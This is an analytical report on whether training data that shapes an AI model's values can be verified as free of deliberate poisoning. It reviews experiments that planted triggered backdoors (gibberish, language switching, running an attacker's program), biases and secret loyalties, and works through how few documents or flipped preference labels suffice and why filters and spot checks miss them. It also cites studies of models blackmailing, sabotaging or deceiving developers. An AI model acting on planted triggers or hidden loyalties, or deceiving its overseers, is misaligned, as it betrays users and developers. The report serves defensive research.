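# Verifying that the data shaping an AI model's values was not deliberately manipulated

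## What shapes a model's values, who could tamper with it, and what verification means

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns its behaviour from data. Its developer writes the training code, but nobody specifies the model's behaviour rule by rule. The model learns both facts and dispositions from its training text, which gives whoever controls that text some control over the dispositions. Dispositions are lasting tendencies to favour certain values, views or ways of acting. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves.

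*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines verification as the ability of developers or third parties to verify claims about an AI system's development, behaviour, capabilities and safety. It lists the verification of training data among the field's open problems. This report concerns a narrow claim, that nobody deliberately manipulated the data that gave a model its values. The difficulty of verifying that claim depends first on how many people handle the data.

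### From web page to assistant

Leading developers seldom publish all their training data, so the example here has to be a research model. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes every stage of training for a family of models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. These models are far smaller than commercial ones.

Training begins with pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Tice and colleagues pretrained their models on 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) from DCLM, a public collection of web text. Anyone who can publish a web page or a code repository can add text to a source like this without entering the developer's systems. Automatic filters check the text. For some of their models, Tice and colleagues also used a blocklist to find discussion of AI and fiction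 about hostile non-human minds, and it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. This kind of filter sorts text by subject and others sort it by quality, but neither kind establishes who wrote a page or why.

Filters also have to be extremely accurate to make a difference against poisoning. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a threat analysis with recommendations for the US government, gives an example based on experiments in which 250 documents, about 287,000 tokens, were enough to corrupt a model. If a filter removes 99.9% of the poisoned data, the attacker must plant a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. The example extrapolates a long way, from models with at most 13 billion parameters to one with five trillion, but even a large error would leave the attacker's share of the data tiny.

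The next stage is midtraining, a shorter run on 50 billion tokens of longer and better text. For some versions of the model, Tice and colleagues added invented documents about AI systems during both pretraining and midtraining. Six other models, including some from Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, wrote these nearly 15 million documents. Some of the model's training text therefore came from other companies' models, which have their own dispositions.

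Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Tice and colleagues first trained their model to imitate example answers in 2.15 million conversations, about 150,000 of them on safety. They then trained it on 270,000 items of preference data, which record which of two answers a person or a model judged better. Their method directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. An older method instead uses preference data to train a reward model that scores answers, then adjusts the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

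Paid annotators, users and other models all write data for these stages. The developer's staff check it, often using a model as a judge. According to Banerjee and Aarne, most post-training data come from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access. They also think developers probably vet this data less strictly than web text, because developers expect attacks to come from the web. They offer no industry survey to support this judgement.

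The specimen's training stops there, but commercial models go on to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt guides the next adjustment. The score may come from a reward model or from an automatic test, such as checking whether code runs correctly. The data at this stage are the tasks and the scoring rules, which engineers write and their colleagues review. Outsiders can tamper with this stage only if the developer trains on user feedback, by coaxing the model into slanted answers and then giving those answers a thumbs-up.

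### How much the data matter

Tice and colleagues trained four versions of their model on text that differed in what it said about AI. They then gave each version 4,174 scenarios with a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. Some scenarios matched the subjects of invented documents that had been added to the training text of two versions. On those scenarios, the version trained on ordinary web text picked the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the figure to 31%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, roughly 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%, while adding the same quantity about badly behaved systems raised it to 51%.

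The harmful documents had much less effect than the helpful ones. They had no effect on a second set of scenarios, for which nobody had written matching documents, and after post-training the version that contained them behaved better than the ordinary one. The effect of the helpful documents lasted. After identical post-training, and with a standing instruction to be helpful and harmless, the rates were 9% for that version and 34% for the ordinary one. However, harmful documents inserted late in training did leave a lasting increase. Each version was also trained only once, and a choice between two written options is a limited measure of how a model behaves.

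OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, gives reason for more caution. OpenAI trained a model the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model, on about 340 million tokens of the same documents, good or bad, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. On the original scenarios, the models still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On realistic conversations and tests of the model as an agent, the good and bad documents led to much the same behaviour, and on one benchmark the bad documents produced the better model. The two studies' results agree for situations close to the subject matter of the documents, but further away the effect seems to depend on what training follows.

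Example answers influence a model's values more plainly. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked models 550 questions about values across 11 topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. When they trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a log of real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a machine-written set of everyday tasks, the probability of a neutral answer did not rise, and the probability of a supporting answer rose by 0.15. As far as anyone knows, neither dataset's makers set out to teach a view on immigration.

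Preference data moved values less in that study, though some shifts were not negligible (with one training method, support on climate change rose by 0.27). Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to standard preference datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same values and so provide little signal. When they built pairs whose values clearly differed, preference training did reshape the model's values.

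*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Claude's developer, Anthropic, tested models in fictional dilemmas that tempt them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such data to about 1%. A much smaller dataset of 3 million tokens worked equally well, even though its transcripts show the user facing the dilemma and the assistant only giving advice. In other experiments, training on documents about Anthropic's principles together with stories of admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the documents about principles persisted through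 reinforcement learning.

The advice dataset is the troubling case for anyone inspecting data. It consists of conversations with people about their own problems, yet training on it changed what a model does when it acts alone. Kutasov and colleagues studied only benign changes. If a similar dataset could cause harmful ones, a reader who searches the data for harmful conduct by AI systems could miss it.

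Training may well not change a model's behaviour beyond the situations it covers. Training on scenarios close to the test improved scores on the test but did not change the results of a broader audit. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An attacker who wants to change a model's whole outlook faces the same difficulty, but one who wants a single behaviour in a single setting does not need the training to generalise.

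### The possible manipulators

Five kinds of actor can reach the data, and they differ mainly in how much of it they can touch.

| Manipulator | Data within reach | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who seed the web | Pretraining text, public code, user feedback | No control over what survives filtering |
| Data contractors and raters | Example answers, preference data | They see only their own share of the work |
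| Insiders | Any stage, including the filters | Access controls, logs, the threat of prosecution |
| A compromised model that writes training data | Invented documents, rewritten answers, ratings | It acts only through the tasks it receives |
| The developer itself | Everything | Scrutiny from outside |

Banerjee and Aarne sort attackers by motive instead, so one of their categories can span several of these rows. They consider states the most likely attackers, since a state can plant data on the web, break into a network or recruit an employee. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely to try, and leave out ordinary criminals because theft and extortion pay better. Their example of a successful outsider is a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories and reportedly weakened the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The evidence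 they cite is an account that the hacker co-wrote.

A compromised model is the least familiar threat, but ordinary practice already gives it a chance to tamper with the data. In the advice dataset at Anthropic, Claude drafted the prompts, revised them and rewrote the final answers. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the final rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%, so one model's edits accounted for most of the dataset's effect. A model with a hidden bias would have had the same influence over its successor if it had done this work.

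Developers differ from others who could tamper with a model because they run the security controls themselves. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security rules, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review that might catch them. A developer's assurance is therefore weak evidence that no such manipulation occurred, even if its security against everyone else is good.

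### What a manipulator might plant

An attacker may only want to make the model worse. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage and expect routine performance tests to reveal it. They are more concerned about subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. They divide subversion into three types.

Systematic ideological bias is a planted, general shift in a model's attitudes, for example towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and it shows on ordinary prompts. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write insecure code only when it detects a government project. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a sophisticated form in which the model schemes for its beneficiary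 across many situations and needs no trigger. They judged that the models of the time could not yet do this.

Banerjee and Aarne consider bias easier to detect than backdoors or scheming, and therefore less worrying. They argue that a backdoor can lie dormant through every test and a scheming model may hide its aims from evaluators, but a consistent bias will show if testers ask enough questions on sensitive topics. This argument is sound for large shifts on subjects that testers think to ask about, but weaker for small shifts or obscure subjects. Banerjee and Aarne also say that people disagree about what counts as neutral, and that it is difficult to trace a bias back to particular training examples.

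Detecting a bias, or even measuring it exactly, also doesn't show whether anyone planted it. The WildChat and Alpaca models learned different stances on immigration from their datasets, though nobody alleges that either dataset was tampered with.

### Four checks

Verifying that nobody manipulated the data means answering four questions. Is this the same data that someone earlier recorded or approved (identity)? Who made it (origin)? Did anything else go into the training (completeness)? Did someone make the data in order to bias the model (intent)?

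Suppose a contractor delivers 5,000 example answers about immigration, each written to mislead by leaving out the facts that count against one side. The contractor signs the file, and nobody alters it afterwards. The developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. It matches the one the contractor supplied, so the file passes on identity. The digital signature is genuine, so the file also passes on origin. Completeness is a property of the training run, so inspecting this one file can't establish it. The dataset fails on intent, but neither the hash nor the signature can reveal that. Even perfect provenance, a full record of where data came from and what people did to it, would only establish that the misleading answers arrived exactly as their author wrote them.

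Intent is also the hardest of the four to define, because much honest activity is deliberate too. A campaign group may publish essays under its own name in the hope that models will learn from them. Companies write web pages to rank well in search results, and crawlers collect those pages too. Tice and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI, curated by a group called Hyperstition, in some of their experiments because such stories might improve a model. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", which settles some cases, such as the contractor's slant, which is secret. The definition is harder to apply to the campaign group, which publishes openly but without anyone's authorisation, because authorisation means little on the open web.

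The most deliberate influence on a model's values is the developer's own choice of them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character and values that Anthropic intends for its model, and states that the document plays a crucial role in training. This differs from a planted loyalty mostly because the document is published, so users can read it and compare the model with it. Banerjee and Aarne remark that the line between "editorial standards" and "enforced loyalty" is already blurred in human organisations. A developer could use the same staff and tools to prepare training data from a second, unpublished document, and the hashes and signatures on those files would be equally valid.

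## Pretraining experiments: how few poisoned documents are enough

A check on training data has to be sensitive enough to catch the smallest manipulation that works. Several groups have looked for that minimum by training models on text they had poisoned. The models are small because pretraining is expensive, and most of the experiments plant a fixed response to a fixed trigger because that is easy to measure. These experiments show that a simple backdoor needs very little poisoned text, but it is much less clear whether so little text can also change a model's values.

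### Measuring poison as a percentage

Before 2024, researchers had mostly planted backdoors in language models during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset after pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned the pretraining text instead and tested whether the effect survived post-training. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then post-trained each model into an assistant using clean example answers and preference data.

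Three of their four manipulations used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model prefer one product to another, or a false fact to a true one. The gibberish backdoor survived post-training and worked on up to 100% of prompts. The instruction-leaking backdoor and the planted preferences also survived, but the backdoor for harmful requests did not. With the trigger present, poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although they often produced incoherent text.

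Zhang and colleagues then tested the gibberish backdoor, their strongest, with less poisoned data. It still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so a fixed percentage of poisoned text was also a fixed amount, and their experiment could not show which of the two mattered. If the percentage matters, because clean text dilutes poison, an attacker who needs 0.1% must plant a billion tokens in a training set of a trillion, and the job gets harder as training sets grow.

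### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. Larger models therefore saw proportionally more clean text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They trained three models for each number of poisoned documents, or 72 models in total.

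The planted behaviour was again to produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so random tokens score very high. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text is visibly degraded at that level.

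With 100 documents the attack failed at every size. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and by the end of training the rise in perplexity exceeded 200. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The poisoned share fell more than twentyfold between the smallest model and the largest, yet the attack worked on both. (Banerjee and Aarne's example about filters uses the same 250 documents, with a lower estimate of their length.)

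The threshold for this behaviour lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, and 250 is simply the smallest dose tested above it. If anything, the larger models needed slightly fewer poisoned documents than the smallest one. Charts in a summary by Anthropic, which took part in the study, show that the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began producing gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 of them, while the smallest model needed 150 to 250. With 250 documents, the smallest model also ended up with the weakest backdoor.

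The earlier results are consistent with this. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, poisoning worked with a million tokens (0.001% of the training text) but did not clearly work with 100,000, the next lower dose. The threshold found by Souly and colleagues, expressed in tokens, falls between those two figures. The match is loose because the two groups' documents differed in length and form.

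### What a fixed number would mean

If an attack needs the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the training set's size, a larger training set no longer protects a model and gives attackers more places to plant text. One person could create 250 web pages, but most attackers could not realistically produce a billion tokens.

Random spot checks can show what a dataset is generally like, but they can't rule out an attack of this kind. If every document in the largest training set were as long as the poisoned ones, the set would hold about 155 million documents. An auditor would have to read about 430,000 of them, chosen at random, for an even chance of finding a single poisoned one. With the same number of poisoned documents in a training set ten times the size, the auditor would have to read ten times as many.

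Anthropic argues that the finding helps attackers less than it seems to, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into a training set, and one who could guarantee a place for a single poisoned page could simply make the page longer. The point about access is reasonable, but the point about length holds only if more text on one page works as well as more pages, and the study's results on spacing cast some doubt on that.

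### Spacing, and clean training afterwards

Those results come from a second behaviour, in which the trigger makes the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of public models released with snapshots from throughout training, so they could resume training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point instead of starting again. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The share of triggered prompts on which the model switched language (the attack success rate) depended almost entirely on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, and hardly at all on the amount of clean text in between.

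The model needed more poisoned samples to learn the behaviour when half of a batch was poisoned than when a tenth was. A batch is a group of examples that the model processes together before adjusting its parameters once, and each adjustment is called a gradient step. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. Fifty poisoned samples contribute to only one step if they share a batch, but to fifty steps if each is in a separate batch. This would explain why the number of poisoned documents predicts so well whether poisoning succeeds in pretraining, where 250 documents scattered across a long run nearly all land in different batches.

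The number of steps cannot be the whole explanation, though. In another test, Souly and colleagues trained the model on batches containing only poisoned samples. Four batches, or about 4,100 samples, were enough, whether the model had already seen 35,000 clean batches or 142,000. A very large number of poisoned samples per step can evidently make up for a small number of steps. Souly and colleagues offer the hypothesis only as a subject for further work.

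The backdoor's success rate declined slowly over at least 1,700 additional training steps on clean text, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned documents had been mixed into the training data. Souly and colleagues compared only three mixtures and drew no rule from them. They also simulated safety training by fine-tuning the poisoned model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, which brought the success rate close to zero.

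That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the corrective data targeted the behaviour that the researchers had planted. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can only correct it by accident. Ordinary safety training covers obvious harms but not product recommendations. This may be why the backdoor for harmful requests disappeared in the work by Zhang and colleagues while the product preferences stayed. Zhang and colleagues also allow for a simpler explanation, that their models were too weak to learn the harmful behaviour properly.

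### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues repeated the test on fine-tuning, where contractors and annotators supply much of the data. They trained Meta's assistant model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Whether the attack succeeded again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

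Souly and colleagues found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The backdoor that makes the model switch to German needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the formula that best fits these runs, the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so a hundredfold increase in the dataset raises it by about a sixth. They warn that many other formulas would fit their data about as well.

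The number of poisoned examples needed doesn't depend on the quantity of clean data, but it does depend on the training settings and the order of the data. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, to a sixteenth, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards removed nearly all of their effect. An auditor who wants to know how many poisoned examples would be too many would therefore need to know how the developer trained on the dataset.

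### A more dangerous behaviour

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that can do users more harm than gibberish. Their models become agents that operate a computer through typed commands, and when the trigger appears, they download and run an attacker's program. The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the design of Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1%, or about 500,000 short documents, was poisoned. They then post-trained the models without poisoned data, using example answers, preference data and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

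The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was a file path containing a company's name, which could occur on that company's computers without the attacker putting it there. In the largest model, after all the post-training, the attack's reported success rate was 92.7% with the file path and 10.5% with the rare string. Preference training and reinforcement learning had barely changed the file path's rate.

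These percentages are generous because Hu and colleagues drew 32 responses to each test prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one response contained the malicious command. The rate per response was 50.9% for the file path and 1.8% for the rare string. The 32-response count suits this threat, since a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But it would be a poor measure of a disposition, because a model that misbehaved in 2% of its responses, evenly across prompts, would score 48%.

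The attack's success rate rose steeply with model size. With the file path as trigger, it was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest, and the rates for single responses also rose with size. These are averages of three runs that varied widely, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle model. Since all three sizes trained on the same amount of text, the rise shows that larger models learned more from the same poison. Like the 2024 experiments, this one can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters.

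Much smaller doses hardly worked. The success rate was zero in every run with 250 documents and at most 1.4% with 2,500, even by the generous count. These documents are short, so 2,500 of them contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in the 250 documents with which Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish. A similar amount of text had very different effects depending on the behaviour. The abstract by Hu and colleagues mentions the 92% and the persistence at a dose of 0.0005% in one sentence, but the persistence result is this 1.4%, from a single run with the rare string.

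One set of runs bears on whether the number or the share of poisoned documents determines an attack's success. Hu and colleagues put 50,000 documents with the rare string into the training text of models of all three sizes, and gave the larger models more clean text. The success rates, from smallest model to largest, were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. Neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents predicts this pattern. With one run per size, chance is the most likely explanation, so the finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough remains unconfirmed for complex behaviours.

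The form of the documents mattered more than earlier work suggested. Sample conversations that showed the behaviour had a success rate of only 3.2% with the file path, compared with 92.7% for ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact. Hu and colleagues suggest that conversations teach a pattern of response, which later clean conversations overwrite, while statements teach something like a belief, which those conversations don't change. This makes filtering harder for developers, because prose has no distinctive format to look for. Ordinary testing would not help either, because the poisoned models matched clean ones on benchmarks and, on prompts without the trigger, produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of responses after post-training.

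### Values have competition

Hu and colleagues leave open whether a behaviour that can't be reduced to a memorised string would last as well. A change in values is such a behaviour, and there is a reason to expect it to need more data.

If a backdoor's trigger appears nowhere in 260 billion clean tokens, the model can learn what should follow it only from the few hundred poisoned examples, and no clean text contradicts them. Examples meant to cause a general shift in the model's behavior compete with all the other training text on the subject. This suggests that a backdoor needs a roughly fixed number of documents, while a general shift depends on the attacker's share of the relevant text. No experiment has compared the two directly, but several results bear on the idea.

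Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, a study first released in October 2025, came closest to measuring the share. They took finished Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and continued training them on many restatements of 52 well-established facts. Some of the restatements were false, for example that Marseille is the capital of France. When 10% were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27% to 33% of the time. Only when at least 90% were false did the rate pass 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. (The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which overstates the result at 50%.)

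So to change a fact the model stated, the poisoned text had to make up a large share of the text about it. That share is relative to the text on the topic, because the additional training data contained nothing else. If few people write about a subject, half of all the text on it may be a few dozen pages. An attacker might therefore need very little text to change what a model says about an obscure official, but would need an enormous amount to change its views on immigration, because so much has been written about it.

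This study has two weaknesses as evidence for competition. Churina and colleagues varied the share of false statements by changing their number, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. They also found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, whereas one would expect the opposite if established knowledge were harder to change.

Studies of preferences and general quality also suggest that the effect of poisoning depends on the poisoned share of the data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that planted comments shifted a model's preferences more as their share of the text rose, and that larger models kept less of the shift after training on example answers. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the general loss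 of quality on clean text also grows with the poisoned share.

Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of documents about badly behaved AI, some 13,000 times as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. Misaligned choices increased slightly, but the increase disappeared after post-training. The two experiments' measures are too different for an exact comparison, and nobody optimised the documents about AI to do harm. Tice and colleagues list it as an open question whether a fixed quantity of text is enough to influence a model's values.

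In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) worked with models of up to 110 billion parameters. They trained one on 190 million tokens about an imaginary shipping dispatcher who follows a charter of principles instead of maximising profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same decision. In tests where the two motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples replaced by ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

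This result suggests that clean data at a later stage can remove a motive that someone planted earlier with a great deal of text. It also shows that a few examples can change a motive when they come late and the other data don't favor either motive. The remaining 8,028 examples fitted both motives, so they did not counteract the 164. The model's motive may depend mainly on the examples that bear on a particular choice, and for many choices these are a very small part of the data. Asking the model about its principles would not have exposed the change, since it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

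### How much training came afterwards

The experiments differ most in what they did to the model after poisoning it, which makes their success rates hard to compare.

| Experiment | Largest model (parameters) | Planted behaviour | Clean training after the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion | Gibberish, leaked instructions, harmful compliance, preferences | Example answers, preference data |
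| Souly and colleagues, from scratch | 13 billion | Gibberish | None after pretraining |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | 6.9 billion | Switch to German | More web text; in a separate test, data aimed at the behaviour |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | Running an attacker's program | Example answers, preference data, reinforcement learning |
| Churina and colleagues | 7 billion | False facts | None |

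The best-known figure, 250 documents, comes from models that had no post-training. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that lasts through realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues did, but they used half a million documents, and their post-training was light by commercial standards, with 200 reinforcement learning tasks and 9,369 preference pairs. They also did no midtraining.

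The other large gap in the evidence is model size. Commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and the trends among small models conflict. The agent backdoor grew stronger with size, while the preferences planted through comments faded more in larger models after post-training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the near-constant number of poisoned documents holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours. Developers could find out by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several doses, and checking which ones remain at the end, as Zhang and colleagues proposed.

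## Fine-tuning experiments: poisoned preferences and demonstrations

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, so the same number of poisoned examples makes up a much larger share of it. A hundred documents are a negligible fraction of a web corpus, but a hundred demonstrations (example answers) are 1% of a dataset of 10,000. An attacker has to write text to poison demonstrations, but can poison preference data just by switching which of two answers is marked as better.

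### How one label moves a model

Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is sound. Answer A points out a serious flaw and answer B flatters the user. An honest rater prefers A.

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The usual way to connect scores to labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers A) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

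Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap brings the probability closer to 0 or 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each pair it tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 1 and B at 0. It gives the honest label a probability of 73%, for a loss of 0.31. If someone flips the label, the loss rises to 1.31. The size of the loss's slope determines how much each label changes the scores. It is 0.27 for the honest label, which widens the gap between the scores, and 0.73 for the flipped one, which narrows it. The flipped label has a larger effect because it contradicts what the model has learned, and at this point it offsets almost three honest ones.

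If many raters judge this same comparison and a share p of their labels is flipped, the effects of the correct and flipped labels balance when the gap reaches log((1 − p)/p). That is 2.2 with 10% flipped, 1.1 with 25% and zero with half. Flipped labels therefore weaken a preference well before they reverse it, and reversing it requires flipping a majority of the labels that bear on the question. But if a trigger appears only in poisoned pairs, the attacker controls every label that bears on it, however large the rest of the dataset is.

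The second stage trains the language model, π, to earn high scores without drifting far from its starting point, μ. It maximises the average of

r(answer) − β log(π(answer)/μ(answer))

where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The best possible solution satisfies

π(A)/π(B) = μ(A)/μ(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, and β is 0.1. The final model then gives the honest answer 98% of the time if 40% of the labels are flipped, but 2% of the time if 60% are. When the penalty is weak, this stage turns a narrow majority among the labels into near-certainty in the model's behaviour, whether that majority is honest or flipped. Real training stops short of this ideal solution, and real models also generalise from one comparison to another.

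Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. The solution above ties the gap in scores to the model's own probabilities, so DPO puts those probabilities into the loss in place of the scores:

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(preferred)/μ(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/μ(rejected))])

At the start of training, π equals μ, so the bracket is zero and one flipped label exactly cancels one honest label on the same pair.

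### How many flips a new set of preferences needs

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) starts from the fact that flipping a label shifts the overall push on the model by a fixed amount at any point in training. The flip removes one push and adds the opposite one, and the two strengths always add up to the same total (0.27 + 0.73 = 1 in the example).

This yields a minimum number of flips. At the attacker's target model, the clean labels would pull the model away with some total strength G, and the flips have to cancel that pull. In the setting of Yang and colleagues, one flip can cancel at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips, or 500 if β is 0.1 and G is 100. Meeting this bound is necessary but not sufficient, because sometimes no set of flips reaches the target. Deciding whether one exists is computationally hard in general.

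G is mostly a sum over the clean labels, so ten times as many labels of the same kind would make it about ten times as large, and the attacker would need about ten times as many flips. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds new pairs instead of flipping old ones. According to Yang and colleagues, the number of added pairs required also grows in proportion to the original dataset.

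Souly and colleagues found that the dataset's size hardly mattered in their fine-tuning runs, but they were planting a trigger. The theorems concern a general shift, which has to compete with the clean data, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The theorems hold exactly only for a simplified model that ranks answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. In a neural network, the shift caused by flipping one preference label changes as training proceeds. Nika and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows everything about the training set-up and can construct a pair of answers that differ in any way the attacker chooses. Under those assumptions, they find that the further the target is from the starting model, the more DPO tends to stay near that model compared with the two-stage method.

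### The first attacks on preference data

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using preference data to plant a trigger that makes a model give harmful answers in general, rather than one fixed response. In RankPoison, by Wang and colleagues, the attacker can only flip existing preference labels, while in Best-of-Venom, by Baumgärtner and colleagues, the attacker can add new preference pairs.

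RankPoison made a model write unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a trigger word, according to a review of this work in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025). The model's alignment hardly suffered on other prompts. Answer length is a convenient test because it is easy to count, but it is not a value.

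PoisonBench, by Fu and colleagues, tests two attacks on preference data. One biases a model towards mentioning a particular brand or politician, and the other makes the model worse in a chosen respect, such as helpfulness, when a trigger appears. The effect increased log-linearly with the share of poisoned pairs, so there is no obvious level that a developer could treat as safe. Models also responded to variations of the trigger that were not in the training data.

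Bowen and colleagues compared 24 models and found that larger ones were more vulnerable. A model with 72 billion parameters picked up hidden harmful behaviour much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor was also stronger in larger models, although that attack worked through pretraining.

### Experiments that moved values

The clearest attack on a value targets harmlessness. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs concerned with safety. These models scored 92% and 95% on safety. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate, often interpretable features, to find 32 features related to safety. They used these features to rank every pair by how strongly it taught the reward model to favour safe answers. When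 they flipped the labels of the highest-ranked pairs and trained new reward models, the safety score fell substantially, while the score for ordinary chat hardly changed.

A developer who checked only the chat score would have missed this attack, but one who ran a standard safety benchmark would have caught it. Shi and colleagues measured only the reward models and did not train an assistant on the corrupted scores, so the experiment can't show how much harm would have reached users.

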